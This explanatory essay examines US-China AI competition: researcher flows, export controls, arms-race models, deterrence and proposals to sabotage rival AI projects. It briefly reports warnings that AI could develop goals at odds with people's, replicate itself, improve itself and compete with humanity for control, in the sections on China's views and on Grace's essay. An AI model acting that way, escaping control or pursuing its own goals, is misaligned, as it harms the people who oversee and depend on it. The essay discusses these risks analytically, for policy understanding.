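### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

Zegart and Johnston traced the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's first five major papers. Of the 201 whose employers or universities they could identify, 111 had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Just 49 had any connection with an American institution, and 31 of those had spent only a year there.

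By June 2026 DeepSeek had published two more major papers, and the number of authors had risen from 223 to 356. An update from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, found that 53.5 percent of authors with known careers had stayed at Chinese institutions throughout. About 30 percent had an American connection, and their work had more citations on average than their colleagues' work.

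These figures probably understate the share of DeepSeek authors who trained only in China. Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research that can mix up people who share a name, and such errors tend to add foreign employers. Their data show DeepSeek authors working in 2025 at Boston Children's Hospital and at an American health company. The name of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, appears among researchers who moved back and forth between China and the United States, though published profiles describe a career spent in China. The lists also include some people who labelled data or worked on the business side.

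Still, the main finding is convincing. China can train enough skilled people to staff a leading laboratory without sending most of them abroad. American training has helped DeepSeek, but the company does not depend on it the way many Chinese laboratories depend on Nvidia's chips.

The data gives much weaker support to the claim that American universities train researchers who then leave. The Hoover update reports that 70.3 percent of DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. But a study of people who wrote papers for a Chinese company will find many who live in China, and it leaves out Chinese students who settled in California and now work for DeepSeek's competitors.

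### Would visa limits slow China more?

Keeping Chinese researchers out of the United States denies China the new skills that some of them would have brought home, but it also lets China keep those who would have stayed in America.

Suppose ten researchers apply to come to the United States and seven of them would eventually return to China, roughly the share among DeepSeek's internationally mobile authors. If the United States refuses all ten, it loses the three who would have stayed, and China keeps them. But China loses whatever the other seven would have learned. For China to lose more on balance than the United States, American experience would have to make each returning researcher about 86 percent more productive. If only half would have returned, it would have to triple their output.

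The calculation treats all researchers as equally valuable and ignores the work the seven would have done in America before leaving, so it makes a ban look better than it should. The real return rate is also almost certainly lower than 70 percent because of how the sample was drawn. A general ban would therefore probably hurt the United States more than China. Zegart and Johnston want the United States to compete harder to attract and keep foreign researchers, and their data fits that policy better than it fits exclusion.

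Narrower limits might work better. A government could refuse people with close ties to the Chinese military, or a company could restrict who works on its most sensitive methods. Neither would reliably catch someone like Ding, who arrived as a student and had become a permanent resident by the time he began copying files 12 years later.

### Would publication limits slow China more?

A company that keeps an efficient training method secret can gain an advantage over Chinese rivals, who could otherwise easily learn about it by reading. Its own researchers still know the method, so the company loses little except credit and outside criticism. But secrecy also keeps the method from American competitors. If they have to spend months rediscovering it, the company's lead grows more than the country's does.

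A government ban on publishing AI research would be harder to justify. The leading companies can already withhold what they want, so the ban would mainly affect universities and smaller companies, which depend on shared work. Chinese researchers might also stop publishing in response, which would matter to Americans because DeepSeek's work spreads quickly. The median citation count of its authors rose from 249 to 681 in a year, and the Hoover update attributes this partly to how fast the field took up the company's 2025 research.

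Even a strict ban would not stop ideas from spreading. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted considered human sources a serious risk with every kind of attacker, and employees can accidentally reveal a method in casual conversation. Withholding a few valuable methods would therefore probably slow China more than the United States, while a broad ban would probably slow the United States more.

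### The channels compared

The leader benefits more from closing a channel when the follower gains a lot from that channel and the leader gains little. The entries below are rough judgements, especially for speed, because the time a follower needs depends on its skill and chip supply.

| Channel | What the follower gets | How quickly it helps | How well the leader can control it | What closing it costs the leader |
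|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying chips | Compute for research and training | Months | Well for now, less well as Chinese factories improve | Sales, and a stronger push for Chinese self-sufficiency |
| Renting chips abroad | The same compute without owning it | Days or weeks | Moderately, since customers can spread their use across data centres | Sales to foreign data centres |
| Distillation | Examples of a model's skills | Weeks or months | Partly, and perhaps only for a time | Revenue, and inconvenience for honest customers |
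| Stealing weights | A complete model, but not its successors | Days | Fairly well against criminals, poorly against determined states | Security spending and some lost convenience |
| Stealing ideas | Methods that improve later models | Months | Poorly | Slower research and harder recruitment |
| Open-weight release | A complete model | Days | Completely before release, not at all afterwards | Foreign users and influence over standards |
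| Movement of researchers | Skills and unwritten knowledge | Months for experienced staff, years for students | Poorly | Researchers who would have stayed |
| Published research | Methods and evidence that they work | Months | Well for one company's papers, poorly for a whole field | Outside criticism and faster progress elsewhere |

Protecting model weights looks like the best trade-off, because a single theft could briefly erase the whole lead and customers would barely notice the added security. Delaying the open release of the very best models would also cause little disruption, since most American frontier developers already sell access to theirs rather than release them openly. Restricting the movement of researchers is the worst trade-off, because the United States would be turning away people it wants.

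Each successful restriction on one channel makes theft more attractive. A Chinese laboratory that can no longer collect Claude's answers has more reason to want Claude's weights, and one that can't rent enough chips has more reason to look for methods that save compute. The United States has been tightening its controls on chips and distillation faster than its laboratories can reach level 5.

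## How one side's effort provokes the other's

By May 2025 China had retaliated against American chip controls by banning exports of critical minerals and rare earths, which electric car makers need. Paul Triolo, who describes these bans in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, thinks talk of an arms race between the two countries is becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy. Whether he is right depends partly on how "arms race" is defined.

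### Does AI fit the definition?

Political scientists usually say that two states are in an arms race when they keep adding to their weapons in peacetime because each fears or opposes the other. AI fits this description only in part, because private companies do most of the building, mainly for customers. Unlike a warship, a model that writes software earns money whatever the other country is doing. If Chinese laboratories stopped work tomorrow, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be competing with one another.

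But the same models can find flaws in the software that armies and power grids run on, and both governments treat AI as a source of military strength. Triolo argues that China's leading developers are civilian companies with little or no connection to its military. That is less reassuring than it would be for shipbuilders, because the military can use a civilian model without rebuilding it.

Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, objected to the arms-race label for another reason in *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, published by Time in 2023. She argued that one side can win an ordinary arms race by getting ahead, but the winner of an AI race could be the AI itself, and then the country that rushed would lose along with everyone else. She compared AI development to a crowd on thin ice with treasure on the far shore. Everyone could reach the treasure by walking carefully, but anyone who runs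 might break the ice under the whole crowd.

The usual reply is that coming second could also be a disaster. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues this in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every domain, to be the most powerful weapon ever developed, and he thinks authoritarian governments could use it to conquer the world. Someone who believes this may race even if they think racing is dangerous.

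Aschenbrenner agrees with Grace that the danger is greatest when two sides are in a tight race, so they disagree less than this suggests. He concludes that the United States needs a bigger lead, while she concludes that nobody should race. Her argument is more convincing as advice against racing than as a description of what countries are doing. Two countries can be in an arms race even if both would be better off without it, and the nuclear arms race could also have destroyed the winner.

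The label "arms race" fits the military and cyber uses of AI fairly well but the industry as a whole poorly, because most of the American spending would go ahead even without a Chinese rival.

### Political uses of the label

American technology companies have often used the rivalry with China to argue against regulation. The AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, a timeline from a research group critical of the industry, lists examples from 2017 to 2023. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned that privacy rules would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. The next year his colleague Sheryl Sandberg made a similar argument against breaking up large companies. In September 2021, 12 former security officials wrote that antitrust laws would help China, and a week later their ties to the technology industry became public.

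Some of the predictions behind these warnings were wrong. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in 2017 that China would catch up in AI by 2020 and be ahead by 2025. Yet American models were still ahead in 2026.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares this lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. The comparison is a good reason to discount what the companies say about China, though a warning that benefits them may still be true.

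People who reject the "race" label can have interests too. Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026) points out that OpenAI has called AI a race the United States "can and must win" while arguing for policies that would help OpenAI. But the Chinese state owns the magazine and would benefit if Americans stopped believing in the race, because much of the case for export controls depends on that belief. Still, the article is right that if each side assumes the other will exploit any restraint, both will speed up, even if neither wanted to.

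### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist who drove an ambulance in the First World War, turned this idea into equations. In his model, a country's effort changes for three reasons. It rises with the rival's effort, because a stronger rival is more frightening. It rises with hostility, which stands for grievances and ambitions that would exist whatever the rival did. And it falls with the country's own effort, because a country that already spends a lot feels the cost more. If *k* is the strength of the reaction, *c* the cost drag and *h* the hostility, then in each period:

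change in own effort = k × rival's effort − c × own effort + h

Suppose two sides with equal effort each have a cost drag of 0.5 and a hostility of 1. The change in each side's effort is then (k − 0.5) × effort + 1, where k is the reaction strength. If k is 0.4, the change is 1 minus a tenth of the effort, so growth slows and stops when effort reaches 10. If k is 0.6, the change is 1 plus a tenth of the effort, so each increase makes the next one larger and effort grows without limit.

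These two races are hard to tell apart early on. If both sides start from zero, effort after two periods is 1.9 with the weaker reaction and 2.1 with the stronger one. After 20 periods, it is about 8.8 and 57. Hostility affects the level where a stable race settles, and doubling it would double that level from 10 to 20. But whether the race ever stops depends only on whether the reaction is stronger than the cost drag.

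When the sides differ, the race escalates without limit if the product of their reaction strengths exceeds the product of their cost drags. Either side alone can therefore always prevent this by reacting less. The table shows where effort settles if one side reacts less while its rival keeps a reaction strength of 0.6.

| Own reaction strength | Own effort settles at | Rival's effort settles at |
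|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | No limit | No limit |
| 0.4 | 90 | 110 |
| 0.2 | 5.4 | 8.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 4.4 |

If one country completely ignores its rival, the race ends at a very low level, but that country has less than half of what its rival has. A race that neither side controls is then one in which the reactions outweigh the costs and neither side will accept the inferior position that comes with stopping alone. If the two countries could agree to react less, they would avoid that problem, since both could stop at the same level.

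Richardson's best evidence was the military spending of Europe's two alliances from 1909 to 1913. The data fit his equations closely but include only a few yearly figures. He also said the equations described what people would do if they did not stop to think. But governments can anticipate a rival's response, negotiate, or decide they have enough.

Richardson's arms are a burden on the country that buys them, but AI brings in revenue, which reduces the cost drag. If revenue reduced the drag from 0.5 to 0.35, a reaction strength of 0.4 would be enough for a runaway race. If AI investment more than paid for itself, effort would grow even without a rival, so rapid growth in AI spending doesn't show that the two countries are reacting to each other.

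The model also leaves out diffusion, the spread of methods from one side to the other. A Chinese laboratory that copies an American method improves whether or not anyone in Beijing has decided to respond to American progress. Neither side in the model can slow the other down, as the United States does by withholding chips. The equations assume that each side knows how much effort the other is making, and that all effort is equally threatening.

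### The security dilemma

The American political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) why some kinds of effort are more threatening than others. A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response, even though neither wants to attack. Jervis thought the dilemma was worse when attacking was easier than defending, and when other states couldn't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A neighbour has little reason to respond to a fortress, which can't be used to invade, but has to allow for tanks being used to attack as well as defend.

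AI is closer to tanks. Anthropic's Mythos can detect security flaws automatically, which helps both people who want to repair them and people who want to exploit them. Beijing reacted with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026), and in August Z.ai said it had matched Mythos. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026) reports that in September China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples of new threats. This is the clearest case so far of an American advance provoking a Chinese effort.

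Withholding chips creates a similar problem. American officials can sincerely see the controls as defensive, because they want to keep advanced computing away from a rival's weapons and spies. Triolo traces the idea partly to researchers who worried about anyone misusing AI and only later focused on China. But the same chips run hospital software and train driverless cars, so Chinese officials can't easily tell whether the controls target their army or their economy. Sullivan's stated aim of keeping as large a lead as possible made it more plausible that the target was their economy.

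Chinese leaders do interpret it that way. Xi Jinping told a national AI conference in July 2026 that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger" and that the United States should keep its chip controls. Two days later a spokesman for China's foreign ministry described American calls to slow AI down as "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War strategy to hold back a rival. Americans had presented the proposal as a safety measure, but Beijing distrusted it partly because it came with a request to keep chips from China.

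Keeping one's own secrets should provoke a rival less than cutting off its chips. A company that hides a training method takes away nothing its rivals already had, and almost every company keeps some secrets. Cutting off chips interrupts supplies that Chinese companies had planned around and shows them that Washington could do the same with anything else they buy. Beijing responded to the chip controls by building an industry that could do without American supplies. The only comparable way to retaliate against secrecy is to keep more secrets of one's own, and China may already be starting to do so. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a July Reuters report that Chinese regulators were considering restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

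Secrecy can still provoke people who distrust whoever is keeping the secret. In September a DeepSeek engineer, Liu Shengyu, wrote on his blog that he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI. He compared Anthropic controlling it to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. According to ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, the post drew overwhelming support on Chinese technology forums, and Chinese engineers are coming to believe that American laboratories are motivated only by hostility to China. Liu also wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", because other companies would build the same models if he stopped. Those companies included Chinese ones, so American restraint alone would not have changed his reasoning.

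### The missile gap

Secrecy about abilities can be more dangerous than secrecy about methods, because a government that can't see what its rival has may assume the worst. The United States did so after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957. Some American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviets would have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

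The missile gap was in America's favour. In September 1961, after American satellites had photographed the likely sites, intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably four. The United States still went on to deploy more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles. Khrushchev tried to narrow the gap by secretly sending shorter-range missiles to Cuba in 1962, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of the build-up, said in 1967 that better information about Soviet plans would have made such a large arsenal unnecessary.

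In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004), Charles Glaser, another American political scientist, calls a state's decision to arm rational if it was the best option given what the state could know about its rival and its own vulnerability. Such a state may still end up at war, but restraint would not have made it safer. Arming is suboptimal if restraint would have served the state better but it armed anyway, because it misread the evidence or because people at home profited from the build-up. Glaser thinks arms races themselves make war more likely mainly in these suboptimal cases.

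By this standard, building some missiles in 1958 was defensible, because Washington knew little about the Soviet programme and a surprise attack could have been devastating. It is much harder to defend building hundreds more after the photographs showed there was no missile gap. The United States continued partly because the Air Force wanted the missiles and the new president had promised to close the gap.

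The United States now knows more about Chinese AI than it knew about Soviet missiles, since anyone can download and test most of the best Chinese models. It knows less about unreleased systems, and as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI the way they can count missiles with satellites. The greatest uncertainty is about what China wants. If the United States bases its policy on a Chinese sprint to superintelligence that isn't happening, it could repeat the mistake of 1961.

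### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, thinks the United States and China are not in a race to superintelligence. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence to secure lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues reached a similar view in October 2026. They see less secrecy and fewer technology controls so far than in the nuclear arms race, and they find little in China's public statements or conduct to suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They add that the United States has not raced consistently either, since it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls.

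China's policies on chips and open models suggest that it is not racing to build superintelligence. Beijing left about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong while Chinese laboratories were short of computing power, which would be a strange choice for a government that expected superintelligence soon and wanted it first. It also lets its leading companies publish their best models, so Americans can study and use them.

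The Chinese government's main plan for AI, called "AI+", is to spread it through the economy by pairing it with manufacturing, scientific research and other fields. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Xi sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries. Sheehan also said that AI is by far the technology Chinese leaders care about most.

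The best evidence on the other side is what Chinese officials and company leaders have said. Chen's September article called AI the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States, and Xi has said that AI will determine whether China can compete globally. But neither was describing a race to superintelligence. The first danger Chen listed was to Communist Party rule, for example from fake videos that spread before anyone can correct them. He wanted more Party control over AI, which could slow Chinese developers.

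The heads of Chinese laboratories are more ambitious. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a May 2026 investor meeting in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he was devoted to building artificial general intelligence. In July Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie told employees that the company would spend two years working on AI that can improve itself, and billions of dollars on what he called "extreme safety governance". According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), by November Z.ai wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist had called self-improvement "a very plain idea".

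This weakens the older claim that Chinese developers are interested only in practical uses. Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute in Washington, already thought they took general and self-improving AI more seriously than most analysts believed. But he told Thompson that the developers see themselves as fast followers who expect American companies to solve the hard problems of safety and security first. A company with that plan wants to stay close behind the leader and has less reason to lead.

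The same words can also mean different things in the two countries. Qian writes that Chinese researchers tend to imagine general intelligence developing slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans more often expect a sudden jump once software starts improving itself. She suspects that each side's vision reflects its resources, since China is strong in manufacturing and short of chips. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence.

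On November 16, 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a much starker warning that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language about these risks to appear in such an authoritative outlet. A leadership that believed the warning would have a good reason not to race, because it would fear an intelligence explosion as much as losing.

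Others give the article less weight. jacquesthibs notes that some people may read it as the journal's view rather than a policy change, that the Chinese phrase can also mean a looser "intelligence burst", and that the article does not call for slowing down.

Chinese officials were also already familiar with the idea. The 2025 edition of the cyberspace regulator's safety framework had warned that AI might suddenly become more intelligent, replicate itself and compete with humanity for control. In January 2026 the Party's main newspaper published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a dialogue on why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. The November warning was new only in the standing of the journal that printed it.

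There is little sign that the warning has changed what China does. Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee advising the government on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first and should not be limited out of fear. According to sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report, he would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told the Wall Street Journal that an existential threat still seemed distant, given how far they trailed the Americans.

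The evidence up to the end of 2026 better fits a China trying hard to catch up than one sprinting to superintelligence. Some Chinese companies want to build self-improving AI, but their government has not given them all the chips it could. An American sprint justified as a response to a Chinese one would therefore be suboptimal in Glaser's sense, though the United States might have other reasons to want to stay ahead.

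China's aims could change quickly, as its response to Mythos showed. Rendall and colleagues worry that China may start racing because Americans keep insisting that it already is. An all-out race would require a lot of computing power in a few places, so one early sign would be Beijing letting in the chips from Hong Kong and giving most of them to a single laboratory.

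## What being first would bring, and whether a rival would attack

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival. Some writers think the first country to build superintelligence would gain one, in which case a lead of a few months could settle the competition for good. If they are wrong but governments believe them, the belief could still cause a war.

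In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that whether one project got far ahead of the others would depend mainly on how quickly AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In important past technology races, the runner-up usually trailed by a few months to a few years. If the transition took days or weeks, one project would probably finish it before any other started, but if it took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time.

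Aschenbrenner made the argument more specific in *Situational Awareness* ten years later. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. The leading country could then use its systems for weapons research. He thought a lead of even a year or two might be as decisive as America's technological advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, when the ground fighting lasted 100 hours.

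### From a short lead to a large gap

The argument begins with AI speeding up its own development. This is already happening to some extent, and Rendall and colleagues point to the large part that coding agents now play in AI engineering. But a laboratory with a million automated researchers would still have to divide the same chips among their experiments. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The experts were guessing about something nobody has seen, but their answers show that the idea has support well beyond Aschenbrenner.

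If research becomes much faster once AI reaches some level of ability, the leader would get there first and be the only one working at the faster pace until the follower arrives. The table shows how much ordinary progress the leader would make in that time if the follower copied nothing.

| Lead when the speed-up begins | Gap if research becomes 3 times faster | Gap if research becomes 10 times faster |
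|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months of progress | 10 months of progress |
| 4 months | 1 year | 3 years 4 months |
| 6 months | 1 year 6 months | 5 years |
| 9 months | 2 years 3 months | 7 years 6 months |

Copying would not necessarily prevent this. In the earlier numerical example, copying keeps the follower less than seven and a half months behind, however fast the leader goes. But if the leader gained 10 points a month instead of 1, the gap would eventually reach about 73 points, or six years of progress at the old pace. The follower would be only about seven months behind in time but would face far more capable systems.

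Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts think espionage would make any such advantage brief. A thief with enough chips to run many copies of a stolen model could catch up immediately, though the leader might use its better AI to improve its security. Espionage is therefore a good reason to doubt that a monopoly on superintelligence would last. But even a brief lead could matter if the leader could disarm its rival within weeks, so much depends on how quickly better AI could be turned into military power.

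### Would superintelligence defeat nuclear deterrence?

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, thinks a lead in AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. In his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he explains that before nuclear weapons, countries had to defeat an enemy's army to threaten its population. A nuclear power can destroy an invader's cities even while its own army is losing. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion by the United States.

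To escape this threat, the leader would have to destroy the rival's weapons in a surprise attack or intercept nearly all of them. A surprise attack would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Nobody could rehearse it under real conditions, so Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent planner could estimate its chances. If an attack depended on 1,000 separate steps, each with a 99.9 percent chance of working, the chance that all of them would work is only 37 percent. Planners could add backups, but a single surviving submarine might destroy several cities.

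The rival can also make the job harder by building decoys, moving its launchers at random and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. If the leader builds an excellent missile defence, the rival can deliver bombs by other means, including smuggling them in. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly out of concern about American missile defences.

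New weapons also need factories, trained crews and thousands of decisions by people who disagree about priorities. Even if an AI designed a drone in an afternoon, building a million of them would still take time. Fearon expects such delays, which would give the rival time to respond.

Fearon's critics reply that people can't judge what superintelligence could do. Rendall and colleagues cite a comparison with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them, and argue that a threat isn't improbable just because it is hard to imagine. Fearon has no answer to an AI that could take control of the minds of a country's leaders. But if planners assume that superintelligence can do anything physics allows, they have no reason to trust their own government with it, so the assumption is a poor argument for building it first.

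AI would also help countries hide their weapons. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), from RAND, advises the American military to look for ways to use AI in deception. A weaker country could use AI in the same way to protect its missiles.

Fearon makes a strong case against the claim that a lead in AI would let the United States or China disarm the other, but a decisive advantage might take other forms. A leader could still outgrow its rivals economically, break into their computer networks, manipulate their politics or defeat countries without nuclear weapons. The countermeasures can also be dangerous. A government that feared losing its weapons might program missiles so that nobody could redirect them after launch. This would protect them from hackers but make a mistake impossible to correct.

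### Why a false belief is still dangerous

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in another chapter of the same collection that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. Suppose Beijing expects American superintelligence to leave China permanently subordinate. Washington can promise to use its power gently, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it had the power. China would then have reason to attack while it still could. Political scientists call such an attack preventive because it is meant to stop a future threat.

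A simple calculation shows why the belief matters. Suppose Chinese leaders count permanent subordination as a loss of 100, and sabotaging American data centres as an expected loss of 15, including the risk of escalation. If they think sabotage would halve the chance of subordination, it looks worthwhile whenever they put that chance above 30 percent, whatever the true chance is. But if they think sabotage would cut the chance by only a tenth, it would not look worthwhile even if they thought subordination was certain.

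*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines the conditions that might tempt a state to attack. The temptation is greatest when leaders expect AI to transform the balance of power. This is a problem for people who warn about superintelligence, because a government that takes them seriously may become more careful with its own AI but also more afraid of everyone else's.

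Despair can lead a government to attack even when its chances are poor. Mueller's example is Japan in 1941, which went to war with the United States because its leaders thought the alternative was worse. The country in the lead might also attack, to stop its rival from catching up. But the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to prevent the Soviet Union from building a bomb. In the early 1960s it considered attacking China's nuclear programme and decided against it.

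An attack over AI also seems unlikely for other reasons. Rendall and colleagues expect many politicians to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine either country starting a war over what looks like harmless research. Mueller adds that China may prefer to follow closely and steal what it can, in which case destroying American laboratories would destroy its source of ideas. Chinese developers do seem to see themselves as followers, but Mueller's argument would be less convincing if American AI were visibly improving itself every week.

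Sarah Kreps, who studies international politics at Cornell University, thinks the riskiest time is the long period before either side knows what the other has. Kreps therefore suggests that a faster race could be safer, provided it is more transparent. Transparency probably matters more than speed, because a fast race conducted in secret would shorten the period of uncertainty but also give frightened governments less time to check whether their fears are justified.

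### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that each superpower threaten to sabotage any attempt by the other to dominate through AI. They hope this would turn the temptation to attack into a source of stability. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

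The threat rests on the idea that one state's superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether or not the state kept control of it. As the AI Safety Newsletter explains, a state that kept control could undermine its rivals' security, and a state that lost control would harm everyone's security. The rivals would therefore want to stop the project.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a state could escalate against a rival's AI project. It would begin by spying on the project. It might then use insiders or hackers to secretly sabotage its training, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's power supply or cooling and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the building. They think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

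A state needs to know a good deal to use this ladder. Hendrycks and colleagues most want to prevent an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems improve AI with little human help. To stop one, a rival would have to find out how much of the research AI systems were doing, how capable the unreleased models were and which data centres the project depended on. Satellites can find a large data centre and indicate how much power it uses, but a state needs spies, hackers or inspectors to learn what its chips are calculating.

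Secrecy therefore has a drawback that is not counted in calculations of the lead. A laboratory that reached RAND's highest level of security would be much harder to steal from, but also much harder for a nervous rival to watch. The rival might then assume the worst, as Americans did before satellites disproved the missile gap.

The comparison with nuclear weapons holds in one important way. Each side stays vulnerable, so neither has to trust the other's intentions. The threats themselves are quite different:

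| | Nuclear deterrence | Mutual assured AI malfunction |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the response | A nuclear attack | A project that seems close to superintelligence |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project has harmed anyone |
| What the response damages | Cities and armed forces | Models, chips and power supplies |
| How long the damage lasts | Decades | Perhaps weeks, perhaps years |
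| What makes it possible | Weapons that survive a first strike | Good intelligence and access to the target |

### Would the threat work?

Critics doubt that a state could know when to attack. AI might do a tenth of a laboratory's research one year and most of it the next, with no clear point at which a rival would find the project intolerable. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr, criticised the plan in 2025. One of them wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that it was hard to imagine intelligence about a rival's project good enough to justify starting a war. A state might act too late if it waited for proof, or attack an ordinary product if it acted on early signs. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risk of losing control of AI, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the plan would need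 changes to meet the usual conditions for deterrence.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone had a plan for it, so it is better to stabilize that impulse than to ignore it. Mueller points out that a vague threshold can also have advantages, because a country can safely go right up to a precise red line, whereas a vaguer threat might keep it further away. But this works only if the country knows roughly what would provoke an attack, and neither Washington nor Beijing has said what would.

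The RAND critics also argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues think burying data centres would be slow and expensive, and that spies and hackers could reach them anyway. Both may be right, since a single enormous training run would be fairly exposed, but a company could spread many smaller experiments across ordinary data centres. As algorithms improve, developers may also need less hardware to reach the same ability, which would make the important targets harder to find.

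Even successful sabotage might achieve little. Companies can restore models from backups and rent other chips, and their researchers keep their knowledge. In the earlier example, a two-month shutdown would cut the leader's gap from 6 points to about 4.2, and the leader would recover half of that loss over the next five months. To hold the leader back for long, the follower would have to attack repeatedly. Supporters can answer that a threat may deter without being carried out, and that a well-timed delay would give governments time to negotiate. The delay would still have to be long enough for them to reach an agreement.

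The most serious objection to sabotaging a rival's AI project is that the rival may be a nuclear power. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, warn of confrontations more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, because the weapons could be more powerful and the rules of engagement far less clear. A missile strike on an American data centre would be an act of war. Secrecy makes a cyberattack a weaker deterrent, though hiding who ordered it might make it seem safer than a missile strike. Engineers who blame a software bug for a failed training run won't take the failure as a warning.

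In a crisis, officials might also make the opposite mistake and take an accident like the Hugging Face break-in for the start of a foreign attack. The incident channel that the two governments agreed to set up could help prevent this, if each side believed what the other told it.

Threatening to retaliate in kind may not deter a country that is already losing. China could accept serious damage to its own laboratories if its attack set back better American ones, which Mueller compares to giving up a rook for the opponent's queen in chess. The United States would have to threaten something else, but China might not believe a threat to start a larger war over a damaged data centre.

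In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry so resilient that an attack would not be worth attempting. This matches the case in the calculation above where sabotage reduces the chance of subordination by only a tenth. The strategy is nearly the reverse of MAIM, which needs each side's data centres to stay vulnerable. Resilience seems the sounder policy for the next few years, because it does not require anyone to identify a threshold or start a fight. But it does nothing to calm a rival that expects permanent subordination, and such a rival might look for a weaker target outside the United States.

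### Taiwan

The weakest point is probably Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips that American AI companies depend on. China claims the island as its territory. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but has long avoided saying whether it would fight to defend the island. A blockade or invasion could stop the supply of new chips without an attack on American soil.

The chips already in data centres would keep working, so American AI would grow more slowly rather than shut down. In the earlier example, if the shortage halved the leader's speed and left the follower's own research unharmed, the lag would eventually fall from six months to four and a half. If the war slowed both countries' research by the same proportion, the lag would not change. Beijing would be taking an enormous risk for a small gain, unless it thought the United States was close to a decisive advantage and wanted above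 all to delay it.

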